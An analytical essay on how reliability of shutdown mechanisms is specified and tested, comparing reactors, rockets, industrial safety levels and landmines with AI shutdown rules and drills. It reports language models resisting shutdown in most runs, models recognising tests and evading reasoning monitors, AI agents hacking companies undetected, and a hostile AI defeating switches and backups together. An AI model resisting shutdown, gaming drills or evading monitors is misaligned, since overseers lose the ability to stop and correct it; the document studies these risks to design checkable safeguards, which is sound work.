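In 1973, ten years before the Salem failures, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set an objective of less than one serious accident from a failed shutdown in 10 million years of reactor operation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* compares this to a speed limit without speedometers or radar guns. By the 3/*p* rule, confirming from experience that reactors meet the objective would take about 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, and the world's reactors have so far run for about 20,000.

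NRC staff later estimated the actual frequency at about one in 5,000 reactor-years and recommended a target of one in a million. They considered requiring a second shutdown system, but nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design, so they recommended equipment to limit the damage if a shutdown failed.

The rule that the NRC adopted in 1984 combines both approaches and contains no failure rate. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*:

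- Every pressurized water reactor needs backup equipment that automatically starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine if a shutdown fails.
- Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second automatic shutdown system.
- Boiling water reactors, the other common type, need a second way to insert the control rods, a system that injects a boron solution to stop the reaction, and equipment that automatically stops the pumps recirculating the cooling water.

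The backups for shutdown and emergency cooling must be independent of the main system and "diverse", meaning that they work differently from it. The rule requires them to work "in a reliable manner" but does not define that phrase. Like the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the rule mainly specifies features that an inspector can look for. The operator must also send the NRC enough information to show that the equipment is adequate.

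Salem's reactors came from Westinghouse, so the rule did not require a second shutdown system there. An NRC task force had suggested one for Westinghouse reactors after the failures. At a review meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how a second system would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. He also noted that the task force had not convincingly evaluated the reliability of existing systems or decided how reliable the NRC wanted them to be.

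Kerr was right that the same staff could neglect a second system too, but it would still have reduced the risk because different hardware is less likely to stick for the same reason at the same moment. In a later review for the NRC, Raughley and Lanik concluded that the 1984 rule had reduced the risk. That is encouraging, although the agency was judging its own rule and serious shutdown failures are too rare to give a precise failure rate.

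### Industrial plant: four safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, refineries and other industrial sites use automatic systems to close valves or stop machines when something goes wrong. The international standard IEC 61508 divides such systems into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when it is needed:

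| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The plant's designers choose the level based on how much the system has to reduce the risk. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the company can accept one overflow in 5,000 years, the protection may fail at most once in 500 demands. That requires at least SIL 2.

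A shutdown valve can rust in the open position for months before anyone notices, because it normally has nothing to do. Operators look for such hidden faults with proof tests, in which they make the system act and repair anything that doesn't work. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate *λ* and the tests are a time *T* apart, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

*λT* / 2

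If hidden faults occur at a rate *λ* and tests are a time *T* apart, the probability of a hidden fault rises from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next. The average is therefore about *λT*/2.

Suppose the tank has a level sensor, a controller and a valve, and all three must work. The sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.003 per year, the controller at 0.0005 and the valve at 0.0065. Together that is 0.01 per year, or one fault in 100 years. The test interval then has a large effect on the result:

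| Time between proof tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,400 | SIL 3 |
| 3 months | 0.00125 | 1 in 800 | SIL 2 |
| 1 year | 0.005 | 1 in 200 | SIL 2 |
| 5 years | 0.025 | 1 in 40 | SIL 1 |

The tank needed protection that fails at most once in 500 demands. With annual tests, the system is within the SIL 2 range but still fails too often, while with tests every three months it meets the requirement. The hardware is the same in every row, so a claimed failure rate means little unless the test interval is given too.

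Besides meeting the numerical target for a SIL, a system must comply with the standard's limits on how far a designer can rely on a single component and its requirements for how engineers develop the system. With annual tests, two complete copies of the tank's system would both fail about once in 3,600 demands if 5% of the faults had a common cause, compared with once in 30,000 if none did.

### When the test misses the fault

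The formula assumes that each proof test finds every hidden fault. Suppose the tank's tests find only 90% of them, perhaps because the operators check that the valve moves but not that it closes tightly. The other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after 20 years. With annual tests, the average probability of failure is

0.9 × 0.01 × 1 / 2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.0145

That is almost three times the figure in the table and puts the system in the SIL 1 range. Monthly testing would lower it only to about 0.0104, because most of the risk now comes from faults the test cannot find. The company would do better to improve the test than to repeat it more often.

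A test can also cause a fault. On 11 December 2005, a level gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A separate switch should have stopped the flow but failed. British investigators found that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and operated it did not understand this, and had left it inoperable after a test. The petrol overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

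The failure rates in the formula are uncertain too. They often come from manufacturers or from databases covering many plants, and a valve in salty air may rust much faster than the average one. A plant with only a few valves will not see enough failures to measure its own rate precisely, but it can record any that occur and investigate if there are more than expected.

### What the landmine protocol lacks

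The table compares the three civil systems with the 1996 landmine protocol:

| | US rockets | US reactors | IEC 61508 | 1996 landmine protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | FAA, and the range at government sites | NRC | An assessor, from an independent organisation at SIL 4 | No outside body |
| Required evidence | Reliability analyses and test plans | Information showing that backups are adequate | Failure calculations and development records | No test data |
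| Tests in service | Before each flight | At regular intervals | Proof tests at a stated interval | None |
| Reports of failures | To the FAA within 24 hours | To the NRC | Kept by the plant | None required |
| Power to stop operation | FAA can withhold a licence | NRC can keep a reactor shut | Left to national regulators | None |

IEC 61508 is weaker than the other two in one respect, because it is a standard rather than a law and depends on national regulators, customers or insurers to require it. At SIL 1, the assessor can be an independent person within the same company.

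Some of these features would be easy to apply to munitions. For example, an outside laboratory could regularly test a sample of stored mines. Periodically testing every mine is harder, because a full test of a self-destruct mechanism destroys the mine. Rocket engineers have the same problem with explosive charges, so they test samples from the same production process and check the flight system's electronics separately.

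A civil regulator's power to stop operation would be the hardest to transfer to the military. A rocket company needs permission before it launches, and an airline or factory nearby has no reason to want the rules waived. An army at war is unlikely to let an outside inspector stop it from using its weapons. Inspectors could more realistically withhold approval when a government buys or exports the weapons, before soldiers depend on them.

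### Software has no permitted failure rate

The proof-test formula fits valves and relays, which can work today and fail next year, but a programming error is usually present from the start. If a monthly test always uses the same inputs, the software will pass every time and still fail on an input the test does not include. Running the same program on two computers does not help either, because both copies contain the error.

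The US launch rules judge software mainly by how people develop and check it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to trace each safety requirement to evidence that the software meets it, and to track every released version. Nobody may approve their own work, and a team independent of the developers must test safety-critical software. The regulations set no separate failure rate for such software. The FAA's draft guide to less reliable systems excludes the software in flight safety components.

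IEC 61508 similarly recommends development and testing methods for each SIL, with stricter ones at the higher levels, but engineers do not normally include a failure rate for software when they calculate the probability of failure on demand. A calculated probability of one in 2,000 can therefore cover only a system's hardware. The unstated assumption is that careful development makes software errors rare enough to ignore. Careful development probably reduces errors, but it does not show how many remain.

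This matters more as software takes over the decision to shut down. At Salem, people could see that the reactor had not tripped and press a button, whereas Starship's system determined automatically when to destroy the rocket. The standard published by TRMC requires such a system to accept simulated tracking data while in its final flight configuration, so that engineers can check its decisions without a launch. Engineers must also consider what happens if a single bit in memory flips, the processor's clock runs at the wrong speed, or a flood of random data arrives.

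A company could simulate the thousands of flights needed for a 99.9% limit, but the result would not cover other kinds of flight or later versions of the software. So the ranges' standard requires independent checks of the software before the ranges approve it, and again after any modification.

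## What do AI rules require of shutdown, and what have tests of it found?

The EU's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 both include a requirement that people be able to stop an AI system. Neither specifies how often a shutdown may fail, how long it may take or how to test it. Experiments on language models have measured how often models resist being shut down, not how reliably a shutdown mechanism works. Resistance ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions.

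### The EU's "stop" button

*Article 14* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing such a system to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system should then "come to a halt in a safe state".

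The words "safe state" matter because stopping can be dangerous too. If an AI system controls the chlorine at a waterworks, an abrupt stop might leave a valve open. A safe state would probably mean closing the valve or handing control of it to a person. The article does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a system that stops within a second but leaves the valve open has failed.

The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The supplier has to build oversight measures into the system only when this is technically feasible, and may leave some of them to the organisation using it. The act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter, and they come under Article 14 only when they are part of a high-risk system.

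A stop button works only if someone presses it. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that the people in charge be able to spot anomalies and know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There is no similar rule about who watches the stop button or how quickly they should react.

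These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt indefinitely unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By comparison, the 1996 landmine protocol's deferral for old mines ended after nine years.

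The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could still set a numerical requirement, since a time limit or test method would more likely appear in a standard than in the act itself. IEC 61508 provides such requirements for industrial plants.

The EU will have inspectors. For the AI systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can enter business premises, examine data, order a company to give access to its systems and appoint independent experts. If a company obstructs an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The landmine protocol sets two numerical limits but has nobody to check them. The AI Act sets no limit, so an inspector who saw a stop button fail once in 50 presses would have no rule for deciding whether that is acceptable.

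### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was more precise about what had to stop. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some modified versions. Before training began, the developer needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping:

1. the training of the model
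2. the model itself, where the developer controls it
3. all copies and modified versions that the developer controls.

The developer also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls leaves out some of the most worrying cases. If thieves copied a model and ran it on their own computers, or the developer had published it for anyone to download, those copies could keep running after a "full" shutdown. The limit is practical, since a developer cannot switch off a computer it has no access to. But it makes the definition narrow in the same way as a bomblet failure rate that leaves out shells that never opened.

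As a kind of backup, the bill would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to have their own ability to shut down any machines on which a customer was training or running models. This could have worked even if the developer refused to act or had lost control. It would probably have added little where a developer owned its cluster, because the same staff and equipment would have been responsible for both the main shutdown and the backup.

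An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have read the unredacted report. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A failed shutdown could have counted as an incident, because the definition included critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm.

The word "promptly" was a weak point because one auditor might have accepted ten minutes and another a day. The bill required detailed enough records for outsiders to repeat tests of whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, but it didn't require such records for shutdown tests. An auditor could have confirmed that a shutdown procedure existed, or perhaps watched a drill, but would have had no standard for deciding whether it passed.

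Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with shutdown. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a system was used and for applying strict standards even to basic functions. The first objection is a fair criticism of which models the bill covered, but it does not show that a shutdown requirement for large models would have been useless.

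### The proposals of 2026

Two years later, on 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order refers to AI agents that had defeated their companies' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It asks officials to study a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works.

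Repeated checks, like the proof tests on a shutdown valve, make sense for software that changes with every release. But the incidents behind the order also show a limit of any switch. If an AI agent does harm for three months before anyone notices, a switch that works within a second cannot prevent that harm. Salem's operators had the same problem on a smaller scale when they restarted the reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed.

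In November, officials recommended that companies have "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor's summary gives no permitted failure rate and no test. Its wording is also looser than the September order's, because an assessor could approve a written protocol without seeing a shutdown succeed. These are proposals, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the organisations that would verify the protocols.

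Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

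Throttling is a sensible option when hospitals or power companies depend on a system, but it makes failure harder to define. If an official orders a company to slow a model to a tenth of its normal speed and the model slows only to a fifth, someone has to decide whether the mechanism worked.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What must stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | A high-risk AI system | The people overseeing it |
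| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Training, and every copy the developer controls | The developer, or the cluster's operator |
| California's recommendations | Proposed in November 2026 | A company's models | The company, or the state in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | The most powerful AI systems | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security |

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would turn off, and when using them would be justified. The first and last questions are partly political, but a tester needs answers to all three to tell what counts as a demand for shutdown and which systems should have stopped.

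Federal law could also take precedence over California's plans. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Blocking a model before release is easier than shutting down one already in use, because no customers depend on it yet.

### Autonomous weapons

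Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, are the closest link between the munitions rules and AI. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

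The decision therefore leaves open whether such weapons will need a self-destruct, self-neutralization or self-deactivation mechanism, and how reliable it would have to be. The drafters have two precedents, the failure rates in the 1996 landmine protocol and the design requirements in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Neither precedent applies neatly to a drone. A mine's self-destruct mechanism has a clear trigger, the end of its timer. A drone might have to stop when it leaves its permitted area, loses radio contact or has targeted a school bus by mistake. Tests of the first two could be fairly mechanical. The third depends on the drone's software recognising the bus, because even a perfectly reliable explosive charge won't go off unless the software fires it.

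The 1996 protocol's definitions also cause problems. A rechargeable battery running flat would not count as self-deactivation, because the battery is not permanently exhausted. A soldier's radio command would not count as self-destruction either. Excluding radio commands is still sensible, because an enemy who jams the radio link also blocks the command.

### What did the experiments measure?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reviews the evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. He wants a system that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent people from asking, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition excludes systems that are easy to shut down only because they never do anything.

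Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Newer models have since replaced all three.

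Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise, and can be difficult to eliminate, in some leading systems and some situations. Thorstad accepts this much. He objects to a further step, from these results to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe, and he gives four reasons:

- Continuing with the maths problems did no significant harm to anyone.
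- This was a single study of a single task.
- Once the researchers told the models to comply, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and most results for the other twelve could even be read as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions can remove the resistance.

The first two arguments are strong. A model that finishes a harmless task instead of shutting down is not much evidence of how a model causing serious harm would respond. The third argument is less convincing, because the three models that resisted most before the researchers added the instruction were also the three most capable. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but an average over all 13 would be a poor guide to more capable ones.

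Thorstad asks whether the evidence shows that shutdown is hard to achieve, but a regulator needs evidence that it works. Norway required such evidence when it kept its moratorium on bomblets after the inconclusive trials of 2006. Even if Thorstad is right on every point, his argument would not show that any model shuts down reliably.

The percentages also do not measure the failure rate of a complete shutdown mechanism. The experiment tested whether a model complied with a shutdown, but an operator may also be able to end the program or cut the power from outside. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model resists one shutdown request in 50 and the outside switch fails once in 1,000 uses. If the two are independent, the shutdown fails once in 50,000 requests. But if the model also disables the switch in a tenth of the cases where it resists, the shutdown fails about once in 500. This is a common-cause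 failure, because the model defeats both safeguards, and testing the switch on a cooperative model would not reveal it.

### The same model, from 72% to 2%

The wording of the instructions made an enormous difference. With an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 needed much stronger wording:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|
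| Comply with shutdown requests | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the current task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |

Thorstad also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, who found that three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers added exact instructions for complying to the strengthened request. The models also stopped resisting when they were given a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

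These results suggest that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and then announced a shutdown that would stop them from finishing it. If so, a developer can easily remedy this by writing a clear instruction.

But they also mean that Grok 4 has no single resistance rate, just as the M85 bomblet had no single failure rate. A test with one carefully written prompt shows little about how a model will behave in real use. There it may read thousands of words from customers, websites and other programs, some of which will conflict with the developer's instruction.

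A 2% failure rate would meet only SIL 1, the lowest of the four industrial safety levels. Even if a model showed no resistance in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, and the result would apply only to that model, task and wording.

### Arguments about situations nobody has tested

Engineers who cannot test a mechanism under every condition argue for its reliability partly from its design. Researchers have tried something similar for AI by working out when a goal-seeking system would have a reason to resist shutdown. The informal argument is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them.

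Elliott Thornley (2024) proved a more exact version. A system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent the press. For example, say the system values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4, and its choice changes the chance of a press:

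| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Expected value at first | Expected value after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the press | 10% | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Press the button | 90% | 4.6 | 3.7 |

At first, prevention is the best choice. The last column illustrates Thorstad's reply that a person's request to stop is a sign that continuing might be disastrous. If the request lowers the system's value for continuing from 10 to 1, pressing the button becomes the best choice. He compares the system to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

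The reply works only if the system believes the warning and cares about the harm. Thorstad thinks it is a strong assumption that a system would disbelieve people pleading with it to stop, or would not care. That may be right, but a shutdown mechanism exists partly for cases where training has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the system caring.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) reached a pessimistic result with a different argument. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any set of goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, many of those goals favour continuing to run, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad persuasively objects that models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he acknowledges that models do this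 imperfectly, and a limit of one failure in 1,000 allows few exceptions.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the motive by training. Their small test agents collected coins on a grid and could delay the end of the game by pressing a button. The researchers rewarded the agents for having no preference between shorter and longer games, and measured this as

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

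where Pr(*L* = *l*) is the probability that the game lasts *l* steps, and the sum covers every possible length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work, because they end the game early half the time, no matter how many coins a longer game would bring. A perfectly neutral agent also delays the end in half its games, which is a problem for shutdown. The hope is that it would not go to any trouble to cause the delay, but the score does not measure how often shutdown would fail, and a simple grid is very different from the company computers an AI agent might work on.

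### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a bomblet, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

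A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the measured failure rate could change greatly. Suppose a model always shuts down when it recognises a test but resists 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see resistance in only 1% of runs, compared with 10% in real use.

Extra runs would not correct this. They would only make the tester more confident of the wrong figure.

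Resistance rates from contrived experiments could be too high as well as too low. A model that realises it is in an artificial exercise might treat the shutdown message as part of the puzzle and carry on where it would have stopped in a real emergency. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may help to tell which error has occurred, but they are less useful if the model is getting better at evading them.

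### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, without a kill switch law, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, but those dates don't establish how much time passed between the order and the end of the last customer's session, which is what a time limit would govern. Withdrawing a product is also less than the "full shutdown" in SB 1047, which would have covered training and the copies running inside the company. Anthropic had evidently kept the models, since they later became available again.

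The episode is good evidence that a government can get a cooperative company to take a model out of use, but it did not test a company that refuses, a model that resists or a stolen copy running elsewhere. Even as a test of cooperative withdrawal it is very small, because one success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

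## Could an AI shutdown mechanism be given a reliability requirement that can be checked?

A regulator could set a checkable failure limit for an AI shutdown mechanism, but only for copies of the model on computers that a known company controls. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one shutdown order in 1,000 fails, the company would need 2,995 practice shutdowns without a failure, or about eight a day for a year. The practice shutdowns would not cover stolen or freely downloadable copies, and they could not rule out that a capable model would act differently in a real emergency.

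### Four meanings of "shutdown"

Whether anyone can count the failures depends on what has to stop:

| Meaning of shutdown | Example of a failure | Who can count failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys an instruction to stop | It carries on with its task | Anyone who can use the model |
| The operator ends the model's processes | A process keeps running or restarts | The operator, or an inspector with access to its systems |
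| The provider cuts computing power and access rights | A machine or password still works | The data centre, and each service where the model has an account |
| Copies held elsewhere stop too | A stolen copy keeps running | Nobody, because there is no complete list of copies |

Obedience is the easiest to test, because researchers can send a model thousands of stop instructions through an ordinary account. But the result depends on details such as where the instruction appears. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) points out an odd result from shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

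A model can also obey someone who has no authority to shut it down. Perez describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A tester should therefore count unauthorised stops as well as failures to stop.

An operator can end the processes that run a model without the model's cooperation. If the model writes a command to block its own shutdown, the command has no effect unless the program running the model carries it out, and the operator can stop that program whatever the model writes. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which proposes a test for kill switches, similarly treats the ability to halt a system as a property of the environment it runs in. This kind of shutdown can still fail for mundane reasons, such as when the software that manages a large online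 service restarts a process that stopped unexpectedly, as it often does.

Cutting power and access may require several organisations to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from Brown University, warns that an agent may hold passwords or digital keys that no human knows about. Nobody can confirm that an unknown password has stopped working, so failures to revoke access are hard to count. A power cut is easier to observe but may not stop the machines. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

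Copies held elsewhere are the hardest to deal with. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies could run at many small sites its developer doesn't know about. Investigators could count the copies they found and stopped, but they could not calculate a failure rate without knowing how many they had missed.

### A sample requirement

For the copies a company controls, a regulator could fill in the seven parts of a requirement like this:

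1. **Items:** every running copy, or instance, of a named model on computers the company owns or rents, together with the programs that carry out its commands
2. **Demand:** a shutdown order from an authorised person, sent through the real emergency channel
3. **Failure:** at least one instance is still running at the time limit, or restarts before an authorised person allows it
4. **Time limit:** 60 seconds after the order
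5. **Permitted rate:** one failed order in 1,000
6. **Conditions:** any time of day, quiet or peak demand, with agents in the middle of tasks, and with any one data centre cut off from the company's network
7. **Confidence:** 95%, from drills at random times.

The 60-second limit is only an example. An agent that trades shares can lose a lot of money in that time, while ten minutes might be safe for a slower system. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of its models in June 2026, 90 times this limit.

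All 2,995 drills must succeed, so even a mechanism that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would be rejected about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure would reduce that risk to about 8%, but the company would then need 4,742 drills, or 13 a day.

The drills would also disrupt the service, for about 40 minutes a day if the company ran eight and each lasted five minutes. The company might prefer to practise on a small part of the service, but it would learn much less about a full shutdown. Suppose the model runs as 10,000 instances and each drill stops only 100. After 2,995 clean drills, the company would have stopped 299,500 instances without a failure. If instances fail independently, each one fails at most about once in 100,000 stops. But a real order has to stop all 10,000, and at that rate at least one would keep running nearly 10% of the time.

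The regulator must also choose the statistical formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which the proposal itself describes as notoriously conservative. With no failures in *n* drills, the inequality gives an upper limit of

√(ln 20 / 2*n*)

at 95% confidence. For 2,995 drills, that is 2.2%. To reach one in 1,000, the company would need about 1.5 million drills. The exact formula for counting failures is a much better choice here, because each drill simply passes or fails.

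### What if every update restarts the count?

AI companies change their models often. If each update restarts the count, the number of drills per day rises quickly:

| Time between updates | Drills per day | Average time between drills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 3 hours |
| 3 months | 33 | 44 minutes |
| 1 month | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 1 week | 428 | 3 minutes |
| 1 day | 2,995 | 29 seconds |

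With monthly updates and five-minute interruptions, the service would be down for more than eight hours a day. With weekly updates, each drill would have to start before the previous interruption ended. The company could run the drills on a separate copy of the service, but that would be expensive and less realistic.

Ignoring updates would be too lenient. If the company spread 2,995 drills evenly over 12 monthly versions, each version would have about 250, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1.2%. A new version might also be better at finding ways around the switch.

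A reasonable compromise is to require different numbers of drills for changes to the shutdown software and changes to the model. A change to the shutdown software would restart the full count of 2,995 drills, while a new model on unchanged shutdown software would need 299 new drills, enough to show a failure rate of at most 1%. A company that releases a new model every month would have to run about ten drills a day. It would have weaker evidence about each new model, and the regulator should say so.

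An assessor could also use conservative Bayesian inference to give the earlier record some weight. Suppose the record makes the assessor 80% sure that the new version fails no more than once in 10,000 orders. Under the worst-case assumption used earlier, the company would then need 1,731 clean drills to reach 95% confidence, instead of 2,995. But the 80% must account for any doubt about whether the new model can defeat the switch, and the old drills provide little evidence about that.

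### Adding an independent backup

The 1996 landmine protocol sets one limit on self-destruction failures and a stricter one that the backup must meet later. An AI requirement could do the same. It might allow 1% of shutdown orders to leave something running after 60 seconds, but only 0.1% after 24 hours. The backup would then have to work in at least nine out of ten cases where the main switch had failed.

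If the main switch and the backup fail independently, 328 drills without a failure are enough, as in the landmine example, with 299 for the main switch and 29 for the backup. With monthly updates that restart the count, this is about 11 drills a day instead of 100. But up to 1% of shutdown orders could leave a dangerous system running for most of a day.

The company should disable the main switch during the 29 backup drills. Otherwise the backup would rarely have to act, just as the self-destruct mechanism rarely did in Norway's bomblet trials.

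*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, which could serve as a backup. Each AI chip would be licensed to perform a set number of calculations, and would then stop or slow down sharply unless an outside authority renewed the licence. Like a mine's battery, the licence would run out without anyone sending a stop command. But it would limit computation, not time, so a licence that lasts a day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. To meet a 24-hour limit, the chip would also need a clock, and it would have to stop completely, because the model would still run on a chip that only slowed down.

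The 328 drills are too few if a common cause can disable both mechanisms, and an AI system might create one deliberately. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive the people who might order a shutdown and interfere with the computers that would carry it out. In their view, a hostile system would try to make several safeguards fail together. The backup should therefore have its own staff, passwords and network, none of which the model can reach.

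### Objections to a numerical limit

Many AI systems differ far more than mines from one factory do. One customer may use a model to answer letters while another connects it to a power station, and a shutdown switch could work for the first but not the second. The best way to handle this is to measure reliability per shutdown order and choose the drills at random from the ways customers actually use the model. If the switch always failed in one unusual set-up that accounted for 0.5% of orders, 2,995 random drills would almost certainly include that set-up.

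Random drills still cannot cover uses that customers have not yet invented. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that uses accumulating test results to estimate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The tester stops when that limit is low enough. The guarantee holds for inputs like those in the tests, so a company would have to keep testing as its customers' habits changed.

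Another objection is that one flaw can affect every copy. If an operator stops 10,000 instances with one command, that is one test, because a single bug could have left all of them running. Counting commands instead of instances deals with this. A flaw that is always present would also show up in the first drill.

Flaws that appear only under rare conditions are harder to catch. A security certificate might expire, or the emergency channel might depend on a network that fails in the same crisis as the AI system. Spreading drills over a year and deliberately breaking parts of the network would reveal some of these faults. Drills cannot cover every crisis, so inspectors would also have to check the design for such dependencies.

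### What if the model recognises a drill?

A capable model might allow every shutdown drill and resist a real shutdown. The best safeguard is to test a switch that does not need the model's cooperation and to make drills hard to recognise. Operators already stop instances when demand falls, and using the emergency mechanism for some of these stops would make it harder for the model to tell a drill from ordinary work. These stops usually affect only a few instances, though, so operators would still need some drills that stop everything at once.

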